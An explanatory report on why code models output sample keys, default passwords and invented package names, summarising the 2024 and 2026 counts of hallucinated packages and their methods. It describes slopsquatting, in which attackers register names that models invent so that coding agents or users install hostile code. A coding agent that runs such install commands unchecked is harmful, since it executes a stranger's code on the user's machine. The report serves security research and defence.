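# Example keys, default passwords and invented package names in AI-generated code

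## Why generated code repeats the same keys, passwords and package names

A code model is a large language model that people use to write software. Some developers copy its output from a chat window. Others run it inside a coding agent, a system that can also execute commands, including those that install other people's software. In both settings the code often contains stock values, such as the sample access key from a cloud provider's manual, the database password "password123", or, in the setup instructions, the name of a software package that does not exist.

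Some of these values only stop a program from running, while others give outsiders access to it. Security researchers have been counting the second kind since at least 2024. Cyberattack investigators are also interested, because a sample value left in an attacker's script may indicate that a model wrote the script.

### Prediction and sampling

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Training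 sets the model's probabilities by running through an enormous body of web text and code and adjusting the model to give more probability to whichever token came next.

A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading token. The software divides each score u by τ before the conversion, so that token w has probability

p(w) = exp(u_w / τ) / Σ_v exp(u_v / τ)

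where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the textbook example, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and τ = 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Always taking the top token, which the field calls greedy decoding, produces the same output every time from the same model and prompt.

Suppose that 1,000 files in the training text set an Amazon access key, that 300 of them show the sample key from Amazon's manual, and that the other 700 each show a different real key. A model that matched these frequencies, and treated a whole key as one token, would output the sample key with probability 0.3 and any particular real key with probability 0.001. At τ = 0.5, which amounts to squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, the sample key's probability rises to 0.99. Real models build a key from many tokens, which complicates the arithmetic, but the effect is in the same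 direction. The user's own key is private, so the model can't supply it unless the prompt or the project files contain it.

Developers of code models add stand-ins when they clean training data. For *StarCoder* (2023), an open code model, 1,399 crowd-workers marked personal data in source code, and for names, usernames and email addresses they separated placeholders from confidential values. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes running a detector over the training code and replacing every key with one fixed marker, every password with another, and real IP addresses with synthetic ones. The cleaning protects the people whose secrets were in the code, but it is unclear how much it adds to the placeholders in the finished models' output.

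Invented answers need a further explanation, since no document contains them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analysed facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They proved a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − small corrections

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies, as they tend to after ordinary training. Models rarely get a fact wrong when many documents repeat it, as with Einstein's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if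 it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Later training does not reliably remove the guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues list SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, among the benchmarks that score this way.

Package names only partly fit this account. A popular library, like Einstein's birthday, appears often in the training text, while an obscure one may appear only once, like a birthday in a single obituary. But if unlucky sampling were the whole cause, restricting it to the more probable tokens would help. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tried this in *We Have a Package for You!* and saw no improvement, although high temperatures made the problem much worse. Many of the invented names also came back when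 they repeated the same prompt. Their later article for a general computing audience, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), describes hallucination as a by-product of random sampling, which understates their own result. The wrong name often seems to be the most probable continuation. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how a false continuation can become more probable than the true one when the correct fact is rare in the training text or different documents write it differently.

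Models from different companies also converge on the same output, though the general evidence for this is in dispute. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models on average. If the models were fully distinct, all 50 would have come from one model. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the baseline for similarity was answers to unrelated prompts, and that much of the measured similarity is what any answers to the same question share. Some of the effect remained under their stricter comparison.

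The evidence for code is more direct. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) found package names that all five tested models had invented. Churilov suggests two causes: shared training text, and naming conventions that models extend too far. The JavaScript framework Ember is an example of the second. Its code refers to modules with names such as @ember/service, which look like separate packages, and models tell users to install them, but Ember ships them only inside its main package.

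### Copied placeholders

A placeholder value is a sample key, address, account number or domain that documentation uses in place of a real one. Some are formally reserved. In *Reserved Top Level DNS Names*, an internet standards document, Eastlake and Panitz (1999) set aside the endings .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost, and noted that example.com, example.net and example.org were already reserved. They reserved the endings partly because, they warned, examples intended only for documentation "can end up being coded and released".

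Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda (2010), in *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation*, did the same for numerical internet addresses. They listed three blocks of 256 addresses each, beginning 192.0.2, 198.51.100 and 203.0.113. No one may hold these addresses, and network operators should filter them out, so a program that contacts one should reach nobody. They also cautioned that older examples had used a larger block, 128.66.0.0/16, which was never reserved, so its addresses can be assigned to real networks.

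Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives every customer account a 12-digit number and shows 123456789012 as the sample output of the command that displays it. AWS does not treat account numbers as secret. Access depends on pairs of keys, each made up of an identifier and a secret that works like a password. AWS manuals show the identifier AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, and AWS's sample credentials file pairs it with a secret ending in EXAMPLEKEY. Anyone who reads code can recognise those two strings. The account number is less distinctive, since someone might type twelve digits in counting order without having seen any manual.

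### Default credentials

A default credential is a stock login or secret, such as "admin/password", that the developer should replace before use. A hard-coded secret is a password or key written directly into source code or a configuration file. Generated code often contains default credentials as hard-coded secrets, because a model that writes a complete, runnable example has to put something in the password field, and the usual values come from tutorials and configuration templates.

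Default credentials and placeholders can look alike, but in practice they differ in who checks the value. Amazon keeps a record of the access keys it issues, so its servers reject a made-up one. A new database has no such outside record. The program that creates it also sets its password, and any string will work. The same is true of the secret that a web application uses to sign login tokens, which prove that a visitor has logged in. If a model fills that field with "your-secret-key" and nobody changes it, the phrase becomes the working secret.

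A stock password is insecure because an outsider can guess it. The usual measure of guessability is entropy, in bits. Each added bit doubles the number of guesses needed to find a uniformly random value. Even a password that looks random has little entropy if the model gives the same one to many users.

### Invented names and how installing works

Package registries are public stores of reusable code. PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript each hold hundreds of thousands to millions of packages. When a developer types "pip install" followed by a name, the installer looks the name up on PyPI, then downloads that package and any others it depends on and places them in the developer's environment. "npm install" does the equivalent for JavaScript. Installing can run code from the package, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, so a package may do damage before the developer uses it.

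The installer looks up packages by name alone. It fetches whatever the person who registered the name uploaded, or returns an error if nobody has registered it. Registration takes an email address, and neither registry reviews first uploads, according to Churilov. Names go to whoever claims them first. Warsaw (2017), in *RFC*, a message to a Python mailing list, described checking PyPI as one of the first steps after choosing a project's name, and reserving the name before the first upload. The draft policy discussed on that list kept PyPI's maintainers out of disputes over active projects.

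Outsiders cannot register every package name. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix, called a scope, and only its members can publish under it, so nobody else can register the Ember names. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and both registries reject names that break their spelling rules.

A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that does not exist in the registry. In tests, a few percent of the packages that recent leading models mention are hallucinated. Some apparent cases are false alarms, because Python code imports modules, whose names can differ from those of the packages that contain them. For instance, developers install the web-page parser beautifulsoup4 but import it as bs4. Churilov suggests that this confusion also causes hallucinations, because several models learn the same wrong install command from tutorials that call a package by its module name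 or an informal name.

Slopsquatting is registering a package name that models invent, so that people or agents who follow a model's suggestion install the registrant's package. It derives from typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a near-misspelling of a popular package to catch people who mistype the name. The same attack is possible with other names that anyone can register, such as web domains and accounts on code-hosting sites.

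### One program with all of them

The short Python program below, invented for illustration, builds a database, produces a report from it and uploads the report to Amazon's cloud. The functions create_database and upload stand for ordinary helper code. The angle brackets replace a plausible package name that nobody has registered. Churilov's latest version also omits invented names that an outsider could claim.

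```
# Setup:  pip install <invented-name>

from <invented_name> import make_report

db = create_database(user="admin", password="password123")
report = make_report(db)
upload(report, account="123456789012", key_id="AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE")
```

The program fails at the upload on the last line because Amazon's servers reject the sample key. The developer sees an error and can fix it by supplying a real key, and nothing leaks in the meantime.

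The login in the database line works for the developer, but anyone who can reach the database and tries a common password can also log in. Because no error message prompts the developer to change the password, it can remain in the public version.

The setup line may give an outsider access to the program. If nobody has registered the package name, the installation fails, which warns the developer. Once someone registers it, the installation succeeds, and the registrant's code runs on the developer's machine before the rest of the program. A coding agent may run the install command itself, without a person reading the name first.

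Investigators can also use each of these values as a forensic indicator, a feature of code or logs that helps them infer who or what produced it. The strength of this evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the value appears in model-written code than in human-written code. The conclusion also depends on the base rate, the share of comparable code that models write.

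| Kind | Origin | Harm | Possible forensic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied placeholder | Manuals, standards and tutorials | Breaks the program: the request fails or reaches nobody | Can appear in scripts and in server logs; people also paste samples from manuals |
| Default credential | Tutorials and configuration templates | Weakens the program: the value works, and outsiders can guess it | Weak for common passwords, which people chose long before code models; better for an unusual string that one model repeats |
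| Invented name | Familiar name parts, or a module name in place of a package name | Fails while the name is free; runs a stranger's code once someone registers it | May point to a model; typing errors and private package names can look the same |

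## The 2024 count of invented package names in 576,000 code samples

Spracklen and colleagues started counting invented package names in February 2024 and released their first results that June. The final paper came out in August 2025 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference. Its figures remain the baseline for later counts and depend heavily on how the team turned code into a list of package names.

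### Models and prompts

The team chose 13 open models, which anyone can download and run, from the top of the January 2024 EvalPlus leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models write correct code. They added three commercial OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Fourteen of the 16 models wrote both Python and JavaScript, and the other two, which were specialised for Python, wrote only Python. This made 30 tests of 19,200 prompts each, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

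Half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The team took 9,600 popular questions per language, half from 2023 and half from earlier years. For the other half of the prompts, they collected the official descriptions of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm and had an open model, Llama 2 70B, turn each description into a one-sentence request for code. They wanted these requests to cover obscure subjects as well as common ones.

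All 16 models invented more Python package names when the question or package had become popular within the past year. The rates on recent topics were about 10% higher, presumably because the training text had little or nothing on those topics.

### From code to package names

Import lines do not settle which packages a program needs. Besides the mismatch between module and package names, several packages can provide modules with the same name, as the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains. Spracklen and colleagues therefore did not read package names off the import lines. They gathered them in three ways:

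1. They searched each response for "pip install" and "npm install" commands. They had not asked for these, and about 7% of the outputs contained them.
2. They gave each code sample back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages the code needed.
3. They gave the model the original prompt again and asked which packages would be useful for the task.

The two questions imitate a user who gets an error about a missing package and asks the model what to install. The team then looked up every name in lists of all packages on PyPI and npm, dated 10 January 2024. A name missing from the list counted as invented. The hallucination rate is the number of invented names divided by the total number of names, counting repeats.

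Install commands supplied only about 3% of the names, according to the counts in the paper's appendix, so the headline rates mostly describe how models answer direct questions about packages. Install commands are more dangerous because the user only has to run them. About 13% of the names in them did not exist, compared with 20% of the names from the two questions.

The wording of the questions may account for some of that difference. Both questions required the model to begin its answer with a package name, unless there was no code to look at. Many short programs need no outside package, and for those the model could not follow the instructions and answer correctly.

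### The rates

The models named packages 2.23 million times. In 440,445 cases (19.7%), the package did not exist, and these cases included 205,474 distinct invented names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open models.

The 19.7% figure pools all the references, so a model that names more packages counts for more. MagiCoder named four times as many packages as WizardCoder 33B, and both are open models. The 5.2% and 21.7% figures are simple averages over the tests. The table shows the share of invented names for the three commercial models and some of the open ones. The number after an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.

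| Model | Type | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Commercial | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4 | Commercial | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Commercial | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| DeepSeek 1B | Open | 13.63% | 27.45% |
| WizardCoder 33B | Open | 14.31% | 14.93% |
| DeepSeek 33B | Open | 16.53% | 17.12% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Open | 26.12% | 35.71% |

The paper reports 3.59% as GPT-4 Turbo's overall rate of invented package names and DeepSeek 1B as the best open model, but both results come from the Python tests alone. Across Python and JavaScript combined, WizardCoder 33B had a lower rate than DeepSeek 1B. The average rate across all models was 21.3% for JavaScript and 15.8% for Python.

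It is unclear how much of the gap between commercial and open models is due to openness, because one company made all three commercial models and the team ran the open models in a compressed form to match what an ordinary user's hardware can handle. In a podcast interview, ReversingLabs' *The Threat of Package Hallucinations* (2025), Spracklen attributed the gap to size and guessed that the GPT models were about ten times larger than the others. Size does not explain the order among the open models, though, since DeepSeek 1B did better than DeepSeek 33B in Python and much worse in JavaScript. Retraining on valid package names cut one DeepSeek model's rate of invented names to 2.66%, below every GPT model's, but the quality of its code fell.

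Different methods can also give very different rates for the same model. A 2023 blog post by Bar Lanyado put GPT-3.5 at 24.2% and GPT-4 at 22.2%, four to six times the Python rates that Spracklen and colleagues found. Spracklen said in the interview that he did not know how Lanyado had prompted the models or what Lanyado had counted as a hallucination.

Spracklen also thought his team's results were perhaps "slightly inflated" because the prompts written by Llama 2 covered such unusual subjects. For a common data-science request, he said, a model names the right packages almost every time. But the appendix doesn't support blaming the model-written prompts, since the questions from Stack Overflow produced the higher rate of invented names in 29 of the 30 tests. Some of those questions needed no code, so the instruction to name a package anyway may be a better explanation.

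### The repeat test

To measure how often invented names recur, Spracklen and colleagues randomly picked 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each ten more times. They tested only Python code, with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B.

In 43% of cases the same invented name came back in all ten runs, and in 39% it never came back. The name came back more than once in 58% of cases, which leaves about 15% where it came back two to nine times and 3% where it came back exactly once. The results for all four models peaked at zero and ten returns.

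For an attacker, how often the model repeats an invented name matters more than the raw rate, which measures how often a user meets any name that does not exist. The attacker has to register a particular name before a later user receives it. Suppose that 1,000 people make the same request and the model invents a package in 5% of its answers. An attacker who registers one of the invented names reaches one user if every name is different, but all 50 if the model always invents the same name.

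The 43% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the team repeated each prompt word for word, while real users phrase the same request in different ways. The temperature setting may also have raised it. In the main tests, the team asked the package questions at a temperature of 0.01, which is close to greedy decoding. *Special Delivery!*, a conference poster by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, reports that the invented name was often the model's most probable output. If the team kept the 0.01 setting for the repeat test, many names would therefore have recurred almost automatically.

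Raising the temperature had little effect within the range people normally use. Most models default to a temperature between 0.7 and 1. The OpenAI models' rates of invented names rose slightly between 0 and 1, then sharply up to the maximum of 2, where GPT-4 reached 8.9% and GPT-3.5 reached 31.8%. The open models can be set as high as 5, and at the highest settings they produced more invented names than real ones.

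*WildCode Revisited* (2025) tested five newer models on prompts that people had typed into a chatbot and found less repetition. Of the 403 distinct Python modules in the resulting code, 47 did not exist, and most of these errors appeared only once. This is compatible with the repeat test, because a model can invent the same name whenever someone repeats a particular question and never use it in answers to other questions.

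### What the invented names looked like

The team measured the Levenshtein distance from each of 76,489 distinct invented names in the Python tests to the nearest real package name. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another, so "card" is at distance 1 from "cart". Of the invented names, 13.4% were within two edits of a real one, 37.9% were three to five edits away, and 48.6% were six or more. A tool that guards against typosquatting by looking for near-misspellings would therefore miss most of them.

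Of the invented Python names, 6,705 (8.7%) were real packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, while only 663 were in the registries of eight other languages combined. The team attributes the npm matches to models confusing Python with JavaScript. Some of the overlap may be coincidence, because npm held 5.1 million packages, about nine times as many as PyPI, and a plausible new name has a fair chance of already existing there. Because "pip install" does not look on npm, these names are no safer for Python users than other invented names. They may look safer, since a web search will turn up a real project.

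Deleted packages explain almost none of the invented names. Spracklen said in the interview that he had worried that they might, since a model that names a package that existed during its training is only out of date. The team listed 12,871 packages that had disappeared from PyPI, and only 133 of them were among the invented names.

Of the distinct invented Python package names, 81% each appeared in only one model's output. This surprised the team, because the 16 models included three from the GPT series, four from the CodeLlama family and three from DeepSeek, and related models presumably share training text. The small overlap limits how many people an attacker can reach by registering one name. Still, two or more models produced the remaining 19%, about 14,500 names. These shared names may make up more than 19% of references to invented packages, because the calculation counts each name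 once, however often it appeared.

### What counts as invented

Even when asked for package names, the model may output an import name. A lookup in a registry list then counts that name as invented if nobody has registered it as a package.

Counting the import name of a real package as an invented package name overstates the gaps in models' knowledge. It is more defensible as a measure of risk, because the user asked what to install. The Python Packaging User Guide warns that installing a package under the name in an import line may bring in an unintended or even malicious one. Churilov does not count a real package's import name as a hallucination if it appears only in import lines, but does count it if the model also offers it as something to install.

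Import names can account for a large share of the package names that appear invented. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), a test on 1,134 realistic code snippets found only two unknown names, both import names of popular packages. Import names also accounted for the largest correction when Churilov rechecked his own count, and all his corrections together lowered the rates by about a fifth. The 2024 rates would not necessarily fall by the same amount, because Churilov took many names from import lines and Spracklen and colleagues did not.

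Standard-library modules raise a similar problem. Modules such as os and math come with Python, so they need no installation and have no registry entry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of counting them as invented. Across eight small open models, the Python rate under ordinary settings rose from 24.7% to 32.3%, and in one setting the difference reached 9.4 percentage points. They describe this as a general flaw in earlier evaluations and did not recompute the 2024 figures. The 2024 study may have avoided the problem. Churilov first checked names against the package lists that Spracklen and colleagues had published and found no standard-library modules among his invented names, which suggests that the lists or their accompanying code already accounted for these modules.

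A fixed list also goes out of date. The developers of garak, a tool for testing language models, warn in its documentation that a list older than the model's training text makes real packages look invented, while a newer list can make invented names look real if someone has since registered them. The first error was probably small in 2024, because the list was only weeks old when the work began. The second is harder to rule out, because the lookup would have accepted any invented name that an attacker had already registered. Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound for this reason, but that holds only if import names and forced answers did not raise the rates by more than this error lowered them.

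Newer models have superseded all 16 models tested. Spracklen said in June 2025 that the best models then available would cut the rates "pretty significantly", and Churilov's 2026 count found rates of 3.6% to 5.0% for five newer models, including an open one.

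## The 2026 repeat of the count, checked against the live registries

In April 2026 Churilov, an independent security researcher, ran the 2024 study's prompts on five newer models. He released a paper in May, and its fourth and latest version, from November 2026, replaces every number in the first three. In those versions he had checked names against package lists from 2025 and counted the import names of real packages as invented packages.

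### Five models and two rounds of checks

He tested two models from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and DeepSeek V3.2. Only DeepSeek's model is open for anyone to download. Each model answered each of 39,969 prompts once. Five of Sonnet's answers are missing, which leaves 199,840 answers, which he calls generations. The model fees came to about $1,160. Because registering a package is free, he estimates that a similar sweep would cost an attacker roughly the same.

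The 2026 repeat used the same prompts as Spracklen and colleagues, but it collected package names from install commands and the code's import lines. Spracklen and colleagues had collected nearly all of theirs by asking the models which packages they would use.

He checked each candidate name against the live registries by two independent routes. For PyPI he used two of its public interfaces, and for npm he used the registry itself and deps.dev, a separate package index. He counted a name as absent only if he found it missing by both routes in both rounds of checks, on 7 and 8 November 2026. If the routes gave different results, he marked the name as unknown and left it out. None of the 14,821 requests hit a rate limit or server error.

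The models had answered in April and the checks took place in November, so he also compared dates. A name was real if its package existed before the model gave it, and invented if someone registered it afterwards.

Churilov wrote down his definitions and main statistical test before the first check, and logged 20 additions and changes to that plan with dates and reasons. He kept the plan in a private repository on his own machine, so his word is the only evidence for the dates.

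### Why the two rates rank the models differently

| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Generations with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
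| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The first rate is the share of a model's package names that did not exist, the same measure as in 2024. The fifth column gives the share of answers that contained at least one such name, which is closer to how often a user would see one.

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by mentions and the lowest by generations, mostly because of refusals. Churilov counts an answer as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code. Refusals contain no package names, so they don't affect the rate by mentions, but they still count as answers in the rate by generations. Without refusals, GPT-5.4-mini's rate by generations would rise from 2.15% to about 3.1%, in the middle of the five models. The rest of the difference comes from how many packages the models name, since an answer with more names has more chances to contain a false one. The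 figures imply about 0.7 packages per answered prompt for GPT-5.4-mini and about 1.1 for Sonnet.

The refusals also make GPT-5.4-mini's rate by mentions hard to interpret, because the prompts it answered may have been easier or harder than the ones it refused. Churilov also ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and he did not test how much that affected the results.

Differences between the models are small. Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini are within a quarter of a percentage point of each other by mentions, too close to separate statistically. Haiku, the smaller of the two Anthropic models, invented fewer names than Sonnet, although Spracklen and colleagues had found that smaller models in a family tend to invent more. Churilov first attributed this partly to Haiku's extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. He later found that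 his code had never switched the mode on, so he withdrew that explanation and has no other.

DeepSeek V3.2's rate of invented package names falls between those of Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini, whereas in 2024 the open models averaged 21.7% and the commercial ones 5.2%. This is only one model, which Churilov reached through DeepSeek's own service, while the 2024 team ran much smaller open models in compressed form. The gap seems to have closed only for large open models, since Djire and colleagues measured Python rates of 35.6% and 12.6% for DeepSeek models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters respectively. V3.2 also may not have been the model that answered, because the service's responses during the same days carried the identifier of a newer model, V4 Flash.

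### Python now worse than JavaScript

For all five models, the share of package mentions that were invented was 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points higher in Python than in JavaScript. In 2024 the average rate was higher in JavaScript. The gap is wider when measured per answer. Sonnet put an invented name in 5.11% of its Python answers and 0.60% of its JavaScript answers, partly because Python answers named more than twice as many packages.

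The reversal also affects the comparison with the older models. Churilov describes his best model, Haiku, as practically level with the best of 2024, but he compares Haiku's rate for both languages combined, 3.63%, with GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python alone, 3.59%. Haiku's Python rate is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's, at 4.38%, and its JavaScript rate of 2.04% is about half of GPT-4 Turbo's 4.00%. The three commercial models of 2024 averaged about 4.5% for Python and 6.0% for JavaScript, and the five models of 2026 average about 5.3% and 2.4%, so on these figures all of the improvement over the commercial models is in JavaScript. This also weakens his suggestion that developers have got about as much as they can from cleaning up package names in training data, because he bases it on the match between 3.63% and 3.59%.

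He suggests that Python's package names may have caused the reversal. They mix hyphens, underscores, dots and single words, and often differ from the module name, so a model has more ways to produce a plausible wrong one. The change in how he collected names may explain as much of the reversal. A lot of JavaScript runs in a browser and needs no package, but the 2024 questions pushed the models to name one for such code as well. Import names may also contribute, because his list for recognising them covers about 1,157 common cases. Rarer ones still count as inventions, which raises only the Python rate.

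In 2024, questions from Stack Overflow produced more invented names than model-written requests in 29 of 30 tests. In 2026 this reversed for all five models, with invented names making up 4.8% to 5.4% of mentions for model-written requests and 2.3% to 3.1% for Stack Overflow questions. Churilov suggests that the model-written requests stray from what models saw in training. That would have been true in 2024 as well, so the reversal makes it more likely that the 2024 demand for a package name had raised the rates for Stack Overflow questions.

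Invented package names were still more common for topics that were recent in 2023 than for older ones, 3.10% against 2.28% on Stack Overflow. The training text of models from 2025 and 2026 surely covers 2023, so a training cutoff no longer explains this difference. Perhaps people have written less about the newer topics.

### The 104 names that all five models invented

The five models invented 2,282 distinct names, 1,746 for Python and 536 for JavaScript. All five produced the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are under 5% of the distinct names, but they account for 42% of the times a model wrote an invented name (2,699 of 6,363). The 2024 finding that 81% of distinct invented names were each produced by only one model therefore probably understates the overlap a user would notice.

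A shared name is more useful to an attacker than other names, since one registration could reach users of all four companies. Because the name is shared, no company can remove the problem by retraining only its own model.

Pairs of models overlapped less. Churilov divided the number of invented names two models shared by the number either had invented, and the average was 0.22. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini stood out at 0.34, sharing 344 of 1,005 names, while the two Anthropic models reached only 0.18. He cannot tell whether DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini share training text or developed similar naming patterns separately.

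He proposes the same two causes for the shared names in general. The Ember modules are his example of a naming habit that models extend too far, but the four Ember names account for only 148 of the 2,699 mentions. Tutorials that call a package by the wrong name seem to explain the 88 Python names better, though he did not trace any of them to a source text.

Fifty-four of the 104 names are one character away from the name of an existing package, and they account for 1,571 of the mentions. Churilov had earlier used a distance of two characters but dropped it because PyPI has 857,000 names and npm has millions, so 81 of the 104 are within two characters of a registered name. A small distance does not show that the invented name is a mistaken form of the registered one.

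Attackers can register only some of the shared names. On 29 April 2026 Churilov sent his list to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that scans open-source packages for malware. He turned to Socket because npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports. Socket reviewed the 18 JavaScript names then on the list and ruled out six: the four Ember names, a package that somebody had already published, and a placeholder that npm holds to keep a name out of use. PyPI's team replied that its list of prohibited names and its spelling rules left 41 of the Python names registrable, but did not identify them. Together with the 12 remaining JavaScript names, that made 53 registrable names.

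The 12 JavaScript names that Socket considered open are still among the 104. The Python part of the list has since changed, and the fourth version may have dropped some of the 41, so Churilov gives no new total.

*Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) adds that a model that writes an import line with one of the Ember names is writing correct code. Churilov's rule for import names applies only to Python, so some of the 148 Ember mentions may not be mistakes. This matters because they make up most of the 209 JavaScript mentions among the shared names.

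### From 127 names to 104

The first three versions reported 127 shared names. Churilov could not reproduce that figure from his stored data, where the old method gives 139 names, 121 for Python and 18 for JavaScript. The new checks removed 35 of the 139. Twenty-six were Python names that the models had used only in correct import lines, and five belonged to packages that already existed. One was a fragment that his software had misread as a name, and he could not settle the remaining three.

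The same corrections cut the number of invented mentions from 7,955 to 6,363. Import names account for 906 of the 1,592 mentions removed, although only 54 distinct names were involved. These names were common because the code using them was correct. Every competent model writes "import PIL" to use the image library Pillow, so a rule that counts PIL as an invented package will count it against all models. Such errors are therefore concentrated among the names that models share, which look the most alarming. They made up about a fifth of the old shared Python names but only about 2% of all the Python candidates.

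Raj and Sahu (2026) ran into the same problem in *Names Can Hurt*. They built a detector for invented Python names and ran it mostly on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Mismatches between import and package names caused most of the detector's mistakes. They fixed the cases in which the import name is missing from PyPI, then reported as their most surprising result that 90 of the detector's 179 flags fell on names already on PyPI, which they describe as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But 54 of those 90 flags fell on six names, including pil and skimage, which are the import names of well-known packages apart from capitalization. Since the detector reads import lines, correct code probably triggered many of these flags.

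The old figures remain in circulation. The security company Secure.com used the count of 127 in a July headline, *5 AI Coding Tools Invented the Same 127 Fake Packages* (2026), and Schipper repeated it in September. The abstract of a conference talk by Churilov (2026) on 6 October gave 127 shared names, 53 of them registrable, and rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. A Taiwanese news article by 張 (2026), *幽靈依賴*, gave the same figures three days later. All four predate the correction and accurately reported the paper as it then stood.

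### An accidental test of publication

On 30 April 2026, the day after sending out his list in confidence, Churilov uploaded it by mistake to the paper's public code repository. An open archive stored a copy, which people downloaded 20 times. He noticed the mistake on 23 July, deleted the list from the current files in August, and on 7 November removed it from the repository's history and closed off the archived copy. A public copy that someone else made in July still contains the list.

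He used the accident to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. The published group was the 104 shared names. Thirteen of these had also appeared in the first or second version of the paper, and the other 91 had appeared only in the leaked list. The remaining 2,178 invented names had never been public. He checked whether anyone had registered a name between the start of its exposure and 7 November.

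A direct comparison of the two groups could mislead, because names that every model invents may attract registrations for reasons other than publication. His main test therefore compared the published names with the 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. He sorted both sets into categories by the name's frequency and length, and kept only the categories that contained names from both. This left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

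None of the 87 published names were registered, compared with two of the 101 other names. The rate was 2.0 percentage points lower for published names, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.50).

The interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 points, but that is a weak result when the background rate is about 1%. If publication had tripled the rate to 3%, a group of 87 names would still have shown no registrations about 7% of the time. Churilov calculates that a study of this size could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 10.5%.

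Two more things limit what the test can show. Few potential attackers may have seen the list, which had 20 downloads and one known copy, so the experiment is weak evidence about names printed in a widely read article. PyPI also blocks many of the shared Python names. By its team's figures, well over half of the original Python list was closed to new registrants, so some of the 87 names could not have been registered. The share of blocked names among the 101 is unknown.

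The 13 printed names had more readers, and someone registered one of them (7.7%) after 47 days. No one registered any of the 91 names that appeared only in the leaked list, but a single registration can't support a conclusion (p = 0.13). The registered package contained only a manifest, the file that states a package's name and version.

### Registrations and old malware

People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. These were 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, a rate of about 1% in both groups. Half of the 24 registrations came within 89 days of 30 April, the earliest after 13 days and the latest after 153.

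One of the 24 contained malware, and npm has removed it. Another is an empty package whose publisher describes it as a name reservation. Churilov did not open the files in the remaining 22, so the number of attacks among them is unknown. Some may be the work of researchers or defenders. Others may be ordinary projects, since a name that a model invents can also seem plausible to a programmer. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how often people register equally plausible names that no model has suggested, which he did not measure.

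The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had once hosted malware. Thirteen are npm names where the registry has replaced the malicious package with its own placeholder. The other ten are names of removed PyPI packages with malware records from before 2026. Churilov calls such names natural targets because the models still suggest them after the registries have removed the malware. This seems too strong for the 13 npm names, because Socket treated a name held by such a placeholder as closed to attackers. Churilov does not report whether anyone could register the ten PyPI names again.

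### Later models, and agents that can search

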